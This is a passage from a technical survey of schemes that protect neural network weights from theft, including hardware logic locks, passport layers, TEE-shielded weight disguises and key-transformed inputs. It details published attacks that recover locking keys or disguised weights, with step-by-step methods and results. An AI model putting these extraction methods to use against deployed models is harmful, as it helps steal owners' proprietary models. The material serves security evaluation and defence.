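A licensed customer can also try to recover the key by querying the chip, because it gives correct answers to any input. Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered HPNN keys this way in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They assumed that the attacker has the published parameters and can see the output scores, but cannot read the key from the chip.

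The attack finds an input at which one neuron's sum is zero, then moves slightly to either side and observes whether the chip's output changes. For the unit above, inputs of 2 and 1.2 give 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0. Raising the first input to 2.1 makes the sum 0.05. If K = 0, the ReLU passes this on and the network's output changes a little. If K = 1, the chip reverses the sum to −0.05, the ReLU outputs zero and the network's output stays the same. Lowering the first input to 1.9 then changes the output, which confirms that K = 1.

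In a real network, the attacker has to move the input in a direction that changes only one neuron in the layer, and can calculate that direction from the published weights. The attack starts with the first layer because a neuron's zero point depends only on the weights and the key bits of earlier layers. The attacker can find the zero point on their own copy of the network, without any queries.

No suitable direction exists if a layer has more neurons than some earlier layer, or if too many earlier neurons are outputting zero. In that case, Li and colleagues trained adjustable multipliers to match the chip's outputs. They then checked the whole layer by using the recovered key to predict the next layer's zero points. If the chip's outputs showed no bend there, at least one key bit was wrong, and they flipped the least certain bits until the check succeeded.

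The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The table gives the result for the longest key on each network. The first two networks classify handwritten digits and the others classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key (%) | Accuracy, random wrong keys (%) | Queries | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fully connected network | 128 | 98.1 | 7.5 | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
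| LeNet | 128 | 99.0 | 16.4 | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

For the two larger networks, random wrong keys work almost as well as the right one, so a thief could ignore the lock and still have a network far better than most people could train themselves. In the original HPNN experiments, wrong keys caused drops of over 73 points. Those drops were probably larger because many neurons share each key bit in the original design, so a wrong key disturbs much more of the network, while Li and colleagues gave each bit only one neuron. Sharing bits doesn't increase the number of bits an attacker has to find, however.

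The attack needs output scores, so it would be harder on a chip that returned only a label. Its zero-point test also depends on the ReLU's completely flat side, and Li and colleagues used ReLU versions of LeNet and the vision transformer. Many language models use smoother functions, although an attacker can still train multipliers for those. Changing the locking operation probably wouldn't help the owner much. Li and colleagues argue that multiplying a sum by a secret number, altering a single weight, or locking a convolutional layer all reduce to problems their algorithm can solve. They suggest putting key bits inside the chip's arithmetic units, where each bit would affect more of the result.

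HPNN's design lets the owner publish future updates openly for chips that already hold the key, so anyone who recovers the key could unlock those updates as well as the original network.

### Passports and serial numbers

Fan and co-authors introduced passport layers in 2019, mainly to settle ownership disputes. Someone can invent a fake watermark for a network they didn't train, so Fan and co-authors wanted a network that would also need a secret from its true owner to work properly. The passport is a set of internal values that the owner gets by running chosen pictures through a trained network of the same design. After a convolutional layer, which produces a stack of grids called channels, a passport layer multiplies each channel by a factor γ and adds an offset β:

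output = γ (W ∗ x) + β

γ = average of W ∗ P₁, β = average of W ∗ P₂

W is the layer's weights, ∗ is convolution, and P₁ and P₂ are parts of the passport. A wrong passport therefore gives every channel the wrong scale and offset. Lim and co-authors adapted the idea to a network that writes captions for pictures, using a key that determines the signs of the network's internal state.

MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, compared passports with their own scheme of transforming the input pictures:

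| Passport-protected network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with the real passport (%) | 94.62 | 75.52 |
| Accuracy with an estimated passport (%) | 70.00 | 35.00 |
| Extra time for training | 15–30% | 15–30% |
| Extra time for each prediction | 10% | 10% |

They took the overhead figures from Fan and co-authors and trained their own network under different settings, so the comparison between the two schemes is rough. They also consider passports awkward to manage, because passports are long and the owner needs a trained network to produce them.

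A score of 70% on CIFAR-10 is a serious leak if the thief has no data, but not if the thief has plenty. MaungMaung and Kiya used 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to retrain networks protected by their own kind of lock, and reached up to 87%. Retraining a passport network on that many images would probably also score higher than using the estimated passport.

The thief doesn't need to estimate the passport, because the network uses only the factors and offsets computed from it. An 18-layer ResNet has 4,800 channels, so if every one had its own γ and β, there would be 9,600 unknown numbers next to about 11 million known weights. A longer passport doesn't necessarily make the protection stronger, because it affects the network only through these few thousand numbers. A thief can replace the passport calculation with ordinary trainable numbers and fit them to a small dataset. In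 2023, Chen, Tian and co-authors inserted a small trainable block in front of the passport parameters. With less than 10% of the training data, their forged passports came within 2% of the real passport's performance.

The Deep Serial Number scheme by Tang and co-authors borrows from software licensing. The owner trains a private "teacher" network, then trains a "student" for the customer to imitate it. In outline, the student S receives an input x and a serial number s, and training pushes it towards

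S(x, s) ≈ T(x) if s is valid, and away from T(x) otherwise

where T is the teacher. Lederer and colleagues record experiments showing that the student keeps its accuracy with a valid number, loses it without one and resists attempts to remove the lock, but no measurement of speed. Training a separate student for every customer could be expensive.

The serial number also serves as a fingerprint for tracing leaked copies. But a customer can still pass on the student model together with its number, and a thief who has both gets full accuracy without an attack.

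### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Most inventors test their locks by fine-tuning the locked network on about 10% of the training data. Lederer and colleagues write that this attack on HPNN "restores the accuracy to 4-11% of the original accuracy", almost certainly meaning that accuracy came back to within 4 to 11% of the original. The literal reading would put accuracy at or below guessing, because the datasets had ten classes, yet the researchers add that the network is not completely unusable. Their table does not mark HPNN as robust, although its inventors present its resistance to fine-tuning as a strength.

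Both judgements can be reasonable. Li and colleagues report that, according to the HPNN experiments, fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training from scratch. The locked weights saved the thief no computation, so by that standard the lock succeeded. The thief still ended up with a fairly good network because the tasks were easy and a tenth of the data was enough. But the experiments cover only a thief who retrains all the weights. A thief who trains only the signs keeps everything the owner learned, and a comparison with training from scratch should include that attack.

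Alam and co-authors reported that, on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and other datasets, fine-tuning with 10% of the data did not raise a Deep-Lock network above the accuracy it has with a wrong key. A small network trained from scratch on a tenth of MNIST, or 6,000 digits, recognises well over 90% of new ones. A thief with that much data would therefore do better to discard the locked weights and train a new network. The lock protects the owner by making the stolen weights useless, but the thief can still reach the accuracy of training from scratch, which is far above chance.

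| Lock | Thief's method | Result | Compared with training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep-Lock | Fine-tuning, 10% of data | No better than a wrong key | Worse |
| HPNN | Fine-tuning, 10% of data | Probably within 4–11% of the original | No better, and takes more computation |
| HPNN | Queries to a licensed chip | Full accuracy | Much better on hard tasks |
| AdvParams | Adjusting the steepest parameters | 56–64% | Probably worse if the thief has much data |
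| Passports | Trainable block, under 10% of data | Within 2% of the original | Probably much better |

Szentannai and co-authors tried to make fine-tuning destroy a network's accuracy. According to Lederer and colleagues, the method splits existing neurons into several that together compute the same result but are very sensitive to small changes, and adds decoy neurons with no function. Any retraining then disrupts the balance, and accuracy collapses. The protected network works without a key, but an owner could combine this method with one that requires a key. A thief who identified the split neurons could merge them again.

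A customer can also copy the network without breaking the key, by training another network on the chip's outputs, a method called knowledge distillation. For this reason, Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* that hiding weights behind a key is not enough. They propose poisoning the network's predictions so that a copy trained on them is inaccurate, which may also make the predictions less useful to honest customers.

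### Locking a language model

Large language models have so many redundant parts that locking randomly chosen neurons does little damage. Removing a quarter of the layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reduces its performance only slightly. In late 2025 the Northwestern University group that had broken HPNN proposed a lock for such models (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *LLA*). The group began by confirming that flipping random signs in language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters caused only slight harm in most tests.

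LLA targets outliers, a few abnormally large internal values that matter far more than the rest. In one study of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, suppressing six top outliers harmed the model more than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. The outliers typically appear in the second block of a model. Each block contains a feed-forward part, which expands a list of numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the list again. LLA finds the neurons there that contribute most to the outliers and shuffles their values in groups of 16 before the shrinking step.

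With X as the input, the feed-forward part normally computes Y = σ(X W_up) W_down. LLA changes it to

Y = σ(X W̃_up) R K W̃_down

K is the secret shuffle, which the chip performs. The owner has already reordered the weights in W̃_down to match it, so the right shuffle gives the original output and any other sends large values to the wrong places. R is a rotation that mixes the important values together. Without R, a random key sometimes left the few critical neurons in place by chance, and the model still worked well. With R, each key bit has a similar effect.

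A group of 16 neurons uses 56 key bits, or 3.5 per neuron, so locking 2,048 neurons takes 7,168 bits. The scheme adds less than 0.1% to the computation. The owner can lock a finished model without retraining it, and a wrong key made the model unusable in every setting Li and colleagues tried.

They then attacked LLA with a method like the one that recovered HPNN keys, training an adjustable version of the shuffle to match the answers of a working model. Each attempt had two hours on one workstation GPU. The attack returned at most 86% of the locked neurons to their correct places when there were 256, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. By contrast, the same kind of attack recovered every bit of a sign-flipping lock on one of the four models. The zero-point attack fails on LLA because the locked layer is much wider than its input, so an attacker cannot change one neuron without changing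 others.

These results show that the key is hard to recover in two hours, but a thief may not need it. LLA puts the whole lock in one block and leaves the rest of the model unprotected. In the 4-billion-parameter Minitron, one of the test models, W_down has 9,216 × 3,072 entries, about 28 million or 0.7% of the model. A thief with access to a working copy could train a replacement for this matrix, or for the whole block, while keeping everything else frozen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could replace the entire block by distillation, but they did not measure how much this would take. They argue that fine-tuning with a fixed wrong key can take more computation than training from scratch. That seems unlikely for a thief who retrains only one block, since training a language model from scratch takes trillions of words. If the owner started from a public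 model, the thief could begin with the public version of the block.

The lock also depends on assumptions about the chip. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither read the key nor run an unauthorised model on it. Without the second assumption, a customer could load a tiny model of their own, switch on the shuffle, and read the key from the order in which the numbers come out. The same method would reveal HPNN's signs. The chip therefore has to check every model before applying the key, as well as resist the kind of physical attack that exposed the signing keys of Intel and AMD server chips.

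*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes an alternative for devices without a secure place for a key. Some of its locks use hardware features as a fingerprint, and the owner can tie a model to a family of devices, one device model or a single unit. Others let the model run on unauthorised hardware but make it perform much worse. These locks need fewer resources, but a thief can still fine-tune the degraded model.

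## Disguised parameters on a processor the owner does not trust

Locks such as HPNN and LLA need a chip that applies the key, and few devices have one. Most phones and laptops have a TEE and an ordinary GPU, and since about 2018 researchers have designed ways to use the two together. The TEE disguises the weights, the GPU multiplies with the disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result. The device's owner can read everything on the GPU and has plenty of time to study it, so the disguise has to withstand long analysis.

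### Why the products leave the TEE

About 66% of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying inputs by weight matrices, and the products inside attention take another 25%, according to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*. The non-linear steps take less than 8%. A phone's TEE handles large products badly because it computes on the ordinary processor and has little memory. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, put the protected memory of Arm's TrustZone at 16 to 64 MB, while one feed-forward matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 112 MB. Most designs therefore keep the non-linear steps in the TEE and send the products out:

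1. The TEE turns a weight matrix W into a disguised matrix W̃ and copies W̃ to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the layer's input X by W̃.
3. The TEE recovers the true product XW from XW̃, applies the non-linear step and passes the result to the next layer.

The goal is to leave a thief at the black-box baseline, as if the whole model were inside the TEE.

With a full random mask, the TEE picks a matrix R of random numbers, the same size as W, and gives the GPU W + R, which reveals next to nothing about W. The GPU returns XW + XR, and the TEE has to subtract XR. But computing XR takes exactly as many multiplications as computing XW, so the TEE saves no work. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Practical schemes have to use a disguise with some regular structure, which lets the TEE undo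 it with little computation.

### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues found four such disguises in the published schemes. A sparse mask S is zero almost everywhere, so it changes only a few weights. A low-rank mask L changes all of them, but it is the product of two thin matrices, L = ABᵀ, so every column of L is a linear combination of the same few vectors. A column permutation Π puts the columns of the weight matrix in a secret order, and a column scaling D multiplies each column by its own secret number.

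The table compares the TEE's work for one input of 4,096 numbers and a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights.

| Disguise | GPU receives | TEE's correction | Multiplications or divisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full random mask | W + R | subtract XR | 16.8 million |
| Sparse mask on 1% of weights | W + S | subtract XS | 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask made from two vectors | W + ABᵀ | subtract (XA)Bᵀ | 16,384 |
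| Column scaling | WD | divide each output | 4,096 |
| Column permutation | WΠ | reorder the outputs | none |

A designer can stack several of these, but Zhou and colleagues proved that every stack reduces to one general form:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Two permutations in a row are equivalent to one permutation, and two scalings to one scaling. Scaling or reordering a mask's columns leaves a sparse mask sparse and a low-rank mask low-rank. A thief who can undo a mask, a scaling and a permutation applied together can therefore undo any combination of them. NNSplitter uses a sparse mask, LoRO uses a low-rank mask, TransLinkGuard uses a permutation, and SOTER and TSQP use scaling. ArrowCloak combines a low-rank mask with scaling and a permutation.

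For a small example, take an input X = (1, 2) and a matrix W with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The true result is

XW = (1 + 4, 3 + 2) = (5, 5).

The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The GPU receives a matrix with rows (15, 2) and (5, 4), and computes

XW̃ = (15 + 10, 2 + 8) = (25, 10).

The TEE swaps the two numbers back, which gives (10, 25), and divides by 2 and 5 to get the true (5, 5).

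The GPU has never held W, but the disguised matrix it held contains a good deal of information about W. The true columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1). The disguised columns are (15, 5), which is 5 × (3, 1), and (2, 4), which is 2 × (1, 2). The disguise changed the order and lengths of the columns, but each one still points in its original direction.

This matters mainly because the thief often has something to compare the arrows with. Many owners start from a public backbone, an openly published model, and fine-tune it on their own data. Suppose the public columns are (1.1, 2) and (3, 0.9). The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way. For (15, 5) it is 0.9995 with the second public column and 0.73 with the first, so (15, 5) must come from the second column. It is about 5.05 times as long as that public column, and dividing by 5.05 gives (2.97, 0.99), which is closer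 to the private (3, 1) than the public column was.

### Stealing with the help of a public model

Most early schemes were designed to stop a thief who had no such model. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the thief had one and could make a small number of queries. In their attack, the thief downloads the public backbone, copies every exposed weight into it, and trains the result on the protected model's outputs. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, one of the twelve combinations of network and dataset they tested.

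| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the thief's copy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | nothing | 81.63 |
| SOTER | a random 20% of layers; scales the others | 79.28 |
| ShadowNet | non-linear layers; disguises the others | 78.51 |
| Serdab | the first four layers | 78.01 |
| Magnitude | the largest 1% of weights | 74.84 |
| DarkneTZ | the last layer | 70.11 |
| Whole model in the TEE | everything | 15.41 |
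| TEESlice | all privately trained parts | 10.90 |

ShadowNet disguises convolution filters by permuting and scaling them, but an attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the disguised weights. Over all twelve combinations, copies of networks protected by ShadowNet averaged 4.28 times the black-box baseline, the same as copies of unprotected networks. The range given earlier for partial protections excludes ShadowNet and Serdab, the two weakest schemes.

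Moving more of the network into the TEE helps, but nobody can say in advance how much to move. When Zhang and colleagues shielded the last layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, they had to put the entire network in the TEE to reach the baseline on CIFAR-10. On another image dataset, they needed to put only 39% of the network's arithmetic there.

They traced the failure to the usual order of work, in which the owner fine-tunes the whole network on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, the private data have affected every layer. With TEESlice, the owner leaves the public backbone unchanged, attaches small private pieces to it and trains only those. The GPU runs the backbone, which anyone can already download, and the TEE runs the private pieces. To keep these small, the owner starts with large ones and prunes them until further pruning would reduce accuracy. Copies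 of TEESlice networks averaged 1.23 times the baseline, and the protection took less than a tenth of the computation that the other schemes need.

This seems to me the soundest idea of the period, since the GPU never receives a privately trained weight. But the owner must plan the protection before training, and an owner with a finished model would have to train again. In language models, the natural equivalent is LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping all the adapters in the TEE as a common defence whose drawback is constant traffic between the TEE and the rest of the device. It instead shields only the adapters that would help a thief most, so the defender again has to guess which ones those are.

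### ArrowMatch

Most schemes for language models still disguise the weights. TransLinkGuard (2024) gives each layer its own secret permutation. TSQP (2025) stores the weights as small integers and hides the scale needed to interpret them. It also trains the private weights to look different from the public ones, to counter attackers who have a public model.

Wang and colleagues then measured how much fine-tuning changes the direction of the columns, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its public original, while the next-closest public column was 0.80 away. Such a small shift is plausible because the owner wants to keep most of the public model's abilities, and other research has shown that fine-tuning changes weights in only a few independent directions.

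Their attack, ArrowMatch, applies the toy calculation above on a larger scale. It matches each disguised column to the public column with the closest direction, estimates the scale from the lengths, and trains briefly to correct the errors. Wang and colleagues tested it on SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and a similar scheme called Tempo. The models were BERT, GPT-2, a vision transformer and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. The thief had less than 1% of the training data. The matching and scaling steps were each more than 98% accurate. The copies scored 1.67 times the black-box baseline on average, compared with 1.70 times for a thief with the undisguised weights.

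These schemes had looked secure because earlier tests often used a much weaker attack, in which the thief trains the disguised weights directly, as if they were an ordinary starting point. Zhou and colleagues later measured that attack too. It reached about 40% accuracy on average, whereas a thief who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on the same data reached 62.5%. Such a test shows that the disguised weights are a poor starting point for training, but it gives little evidence of how hard the disguise is to remove.

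### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of every column. The TEE mixes the columns of W into one secret vector v. It then replaces each column w with

p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and permutes the results. In the toy example, let v be the sum of the two columns, (4, 3). With p = 2 and q = 1, the first column becomes (6, 7). With p = 5 and q = −3, the second becomes (3, −4), which points nowhere near (3, 1). After the swap, the GPU returns (−5, 20). The TEE swaps these back to (20, −5) and needs only one more product, Xv = 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting 1 × 10 and −3 × 10 gives (10, 25), and dividing by 2 and 5 gives (5, 5) again.

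Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than the black-box baseline. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large system of linear equations that each contain a small random error. Much of modern cryptography relies on that problem being hard.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to break ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same vector v to every column. In a matrix with hundreds of columns, v stands out as the direction along which the columns differ most, and singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds it. In the layers the paper checked, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction. The thief then removes the component along v from both the disguised and the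 public columns. BERT's columns have 768 entries, so 767 dimensions remain, and within those the disguised columns still point where they did before v was added. Matching therefore works again, and the thief can solve for p and the amount of v in each column.

The attack needs the public backbone and the disguised weights, but no queries and no labelled data. On BERT it took under 12 seconds. Across six combinations of model and task it put 99.92–100% of the columns back in their places. The three classifiers gave these results:

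| Model and task | Private model's accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) | Same answer from both (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92.37 | 90.78 | 94.39 |
| BERT, film-review sentiment | 91.63 | 91.86 | 99.54 |
| GPT-2, film-review sentiment | 90.83 | 91.06 | 97.94 |

Liu and colleagues did not measure a black-box baseline. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the baseline for BERT on the same sentiment task was 58.2%, even though the thief had up to 1% of the training data.

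The LWE argument had a logical gap. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation to look like an LWE problem, and they lost a scale factor when rounding the numbers. They had also checked that the differences between public and private weights were distributed like LWE's random errors. All 73 protected matrices in BERT passed this check, but the attack still restored every column.

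An obvious repair is to use more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT and compared the TEE's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic of running all the protected products inside it:

| Secret vectors | Copy agrees with private model (%) | TEE's correction, as a share of doing all the products itself (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.54 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 95.53 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 90.02 | 25 |
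| 256 | 74.43 | 50 |
| 512 | 48.05 | 100 |

The sentiment task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about what random guessing would give. The repair stops the thief only when the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU.

### Noise that the TEE reuses

Disguising W is not enough if the GPU sees everything else. The input to one layer and the input to the next can reveal the true outputs in between, and a thief with enough inputs and outputs can solve for the weights, much as in the three-query example in the section on encryption. To counter this, TransLinkGuard adds random noise m to some of the values it sends to the GPU. The GPU computes (X + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW.

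The TEE then needs mW, which is a full-sized product whenever m is new. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Saini and colleagues measured this product at over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. With fresh noise, the first word of the reply to a 128-token prompt would take 187 seconds. A shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors and their products when the program starts, say ten of each, and make "new" noise by mixing the ten in random proportions. This reduces the wait to 3.61 seconds.

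However, every mixture of the ten noise vectors lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the real values have 14,336 dimensions. A thief who controls the device can give the TEE a row of zeros in place of the GPU's result, and the TEE then returns only noise. Slightly more than ten such rows reveal the whole ten-dimensional space, which lets the thief filter the noise out. The thief then sends a row with a single 1 in the first position, sees where the 1 ends up, and repeats this for every position to recover the permutation.

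The attack took 14,346 queries and about six minutes for one of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the whole model would take a few hours. One layer of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 101 minutes. The recovered 8-billion-parameter model was an exact copy. It scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and it ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE. Preparing more noise vectors only lengthens the attack proportionally, and a TEE with 128 MB has room for at most 56 per layer.

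Unlike the matching attacks, this one needs no public backbone, so it also threatens models that their owners trained from scratch. But Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the schemes. They argue that TransLinkGuard would have to reuse noise to run a large language model at a tolerable speed, but they do not show that it does reuse noise. The thief also has to feed the TEE invented values, and a TEE that checked the GPU's work might notice. SOTER and TSQP do check it, by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones. Saini and colleagues broke these checks too, because the test inputs are also mixtures of ten stored vectors.

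### Comparing several disguises of the same weights

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and proposed covering every weight with a low-rank mask. To save memory, LoRO builds the masks for all layers from a few shared factors. In the paper's own measurements, a stolen copy reached 0.94 times the baseline, against at least 3.37 times for earlier schemes, and the model took 1.49 times as long to run. LoRO and ArrowCloak also change their masks from time to time so that a thief can't keep collecting evidence about the same one.

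Collapse, which Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, uses those changes to attack the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. Each new disguise gives the thief another view of the same underlying weights. The thief takes a block of columns from each of two views and counts the independent directions in the two blocks combined. The more hidden columns the blocks have in common, the lower the count. By swapping columns in and out, the thief can line up the two views without knowing the true order of either.

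With four aligned views, the thief can separate the fixed weights from the changing low-rank masks. The thief then uses the public backbone to recover the true order of the columns and their approximate scale. The weights furthest from their public values are probably the ones that a sparse mask altered, so the thief replaces them with the public values and fine-tunes on at most 1% of the training data.

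Zhou and colleagues tested this on BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are averages over ten combinations of model and task:

| Disguise | Training the disguised weights directly (%) | Collapse (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NNSplitter | 39.61 | 90.54 |
| LoRO | 41.07 | 90.63 |
| TSQP | 40.46 | 90.53 |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04 | 90.59 |
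| ArrowCloak | 40.97 | 90.33 |
| All four disguises combined | 39.69 | 89.97 |

The black-box baseline accuracy was 62.51%, and a thief with the undisguised weights reached 91.11%. Combining all four disguises lowered the thief's accuracy by about half a percentage point. For LoRO, the copy's accuracy was 1.45 times the baseline, whereas the LoRO paper reported 0.94 times.

Each figure comes from a single run, and Zhou and colleagues implemented only the weight disguises, not the complete systems. The tasks are classification tests, mostly on short texts, and the largest model is small by current standards. I don't expect larger models to help the owner much, since the linear algebra works the same way on bigger matrices, and Liu and colleagues found that their shared direction should get easier to estimate as matrices get wider. A better public model does narrow the gap, though, because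 the thief starts with more of what the owner was trying to protect. The baseline averaged 56% for BERT and 70% for the larger Qwen model.

### Stronger mixing

All of these attacks on the weights rely on each disguised column containing just one true column, so Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises. In one, each column that the GPU receives is a sum of two true columns with secret scales. The other mixes the rows in the same way, and the TEE transforms the input X to match. Both take little computation for the TEE to undo. In their prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds with the extended disguise and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's arithmetic took only about 5 of those milliseconds, and most of the rest went on moving data and recovering results. The prototype was written in Python, so a production version would be faster, but given these proportions, the GPU's speed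 probably no longer limits these schemes.

Against the extended disguise, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as the baseline, with results ranging from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline. However, Zhou and colleagues state that they did not adapt Collapse to the new disguise and do not claim general security. Collapse looks for single columns, so it fails when there are none to find, but a thief who knew about the change would look for pairs. BERT's 768 columns form about 295,000 pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all, so the column mixing alone would probably not stop such a thief for long. The row mixing is a more serious obstacle because it also scrambles the comparison with the public model. Nobody has shown whether an adapted attack can get past both. Attack results on ArrowCloak were also close to the baseline when its inventors tested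 it against the attack it was designed to stop.

Amulet, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, goes further and mixes every column with every other. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W̃ = Q₁⁻¹ W Q₂

where Q₁ and Q₂ are secret random matrices, and Q₁⁻¹ undoes Q₁. The layer's input arrives already multiplied by Q₁, which cancels, and the output leaves multiplied by Q₂, which the next layer cancels in turn. The TEE does the expensive mixing once, before the model runs. After that it handles only the original input and the final output, so it needs two exchanges with the GPU however many layers the model has.

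The non-linear steps are the hard part, because applying the ReLU to a mixture of values does not give the same mixture of their ReLUs. Amulet's GPU first multiplies the mixture by prepared matrices. This produces a larger, shuffled table in which each true value appears several times, multiplied by secret positive numbers. Multiplying a value by a positive number multiplies its ReLU by the same number (the ReLU of 5x is 5 times the ReLU of x), so the GPU can apply the ReLU to the table and then convert the result back into a mixture.

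Models protected in this way took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times as fast as models that ran entirely in the TEE. Protection also increased the size of a 90 MB image classifier to 266 MB. The TEE has to prepare fresh random material for every run, which took about 0.7 seconds for a small GPT-2. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle, but a language model runs once for every token, so preparing for a long answer might take a lot of idle time.

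Mao and colleagues prove that what the GPU sees of any single layer contains no information about that layer's weights, and conclude that the same holds for the whole model. I doubt the second step. In an attention block, Amulet disguises the value matrix as N⁻¹W_vS and the output matrix as S⁻¹W_oN, with the same N in both because the block's input and output have to match. A thief who multiplies the two disguised matrices gets

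N⁻¹ (W_v W_o) N

since S cancels. This product has exactly the same eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, as the true W_vW_o. The leak is small compared with the weights themselves, and it may not lead to a practical attack. But it is information, and a thief could at least use it to check which public backbone the owner started from. With a backbone in hand, it might also help to estimate N.

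Among later defences, *MirageNet* (2026) also keeps the keys in the TEE and is meant to limit thieves to black-box attacks. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes as either slow, because they consult the TEE too often, or insecure, which is a fair description of those that came before Amulet.

### What the disguises leave visible

All these schemes assume that the thief knows the architecture. Saini and colleagues assume that the thief has the complete design from the beginning. Zhou and colleagues note that the backbone's design is public, so a thief only has to recover the weight matrices to build a copy. The disguises would reveal much of the design anyway, because a matrix with permuted, scaled or masked columns keeps its original dimensions, and the GPU's owner can see the order of the matrix products. If the model owner's main asset is an unusual arrangement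 of layers, disguising the weights leaves most of that arrangement visible on the GPU.

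## Inputs that must be transformed with a secret key

The obfuscation described so far needs a TEE to undo it. An owner can avoid special hardware by training the network on images transformed with a secret key. Authorised users then transform each new image with the same key before giving it to the network. A thief who copies the network and gives it ordinary images gets poor answers. Nearly all the research on this approach concerns images.

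### A secret pattern added to each picture

An adversarial example is a picture with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give a wrong answer. Chen and Wu (2018), in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, reversed this idea by training a network to give wrong answers on ordinary pictures and right answers once a secret module had slightly changed them. Wu and Chen (2020) give the details in *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks*, a patent application for the same design.

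A module G turns a raw picture x_r into a processed picture x_p = G(x_r), which the network then classifies. Let q_p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class for the processed picture, and q_r the probability it gives for the raw one. The owner trains the network, and in some versions the module too, to minimise

E = −α log q_p + β q_r + γ‖x_p − x_r‖

The first term is the usual training loss. The second grows when the network recognises a raw picture, and the third keeps the change small. Wu and Chen set α and β to 1 and weighted the third term at only 0.01, so this example ignores it. An ordinary network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for both the transformed and the raw picture has a loss of 0.105 + 0.9, or about 1. If its probability for the raw picture drops to 0.05, the loss drops to about 0.16.

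The experiments tested three kinds of module. A fixed module adds the same random pattern to every picture. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it raises 20% of pixels by 0.1, lowers 20% by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. A learned module also adds the same pattern to every picture, but the pattern is trained together with the model's weights. A generator is a very small network that computes a different pattern for each picture.

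Wu and Chen then tested their own scheme against three kinds of thief. The simplest copies the network and gives it raw images. The next knows how the owner generates fixed patterns but not which pattern the owner chose, and adds random patterns of the same kind. The best-equipped has some images from both before and after processing, and learns the module from these pairs. The table gives the results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, on which an unprotected network scored 92.63%.

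| Accuracy (%) | Fixed | Learned | Generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real module | 91.65 | 92.56 | 92.55 |
| Raw pictures | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| Random pattern, average | 66.23 | 55.37 | 3.17 |
| Random pattern, best | 78.96 | 79.42 | 4.95 |
| Pairs from 10% of training pictures, best | one pair is enough | one pair is enough | 82.11 |
| Pairs from all training pictures, best | one pair is enough | one pair is enough | 86.00 |

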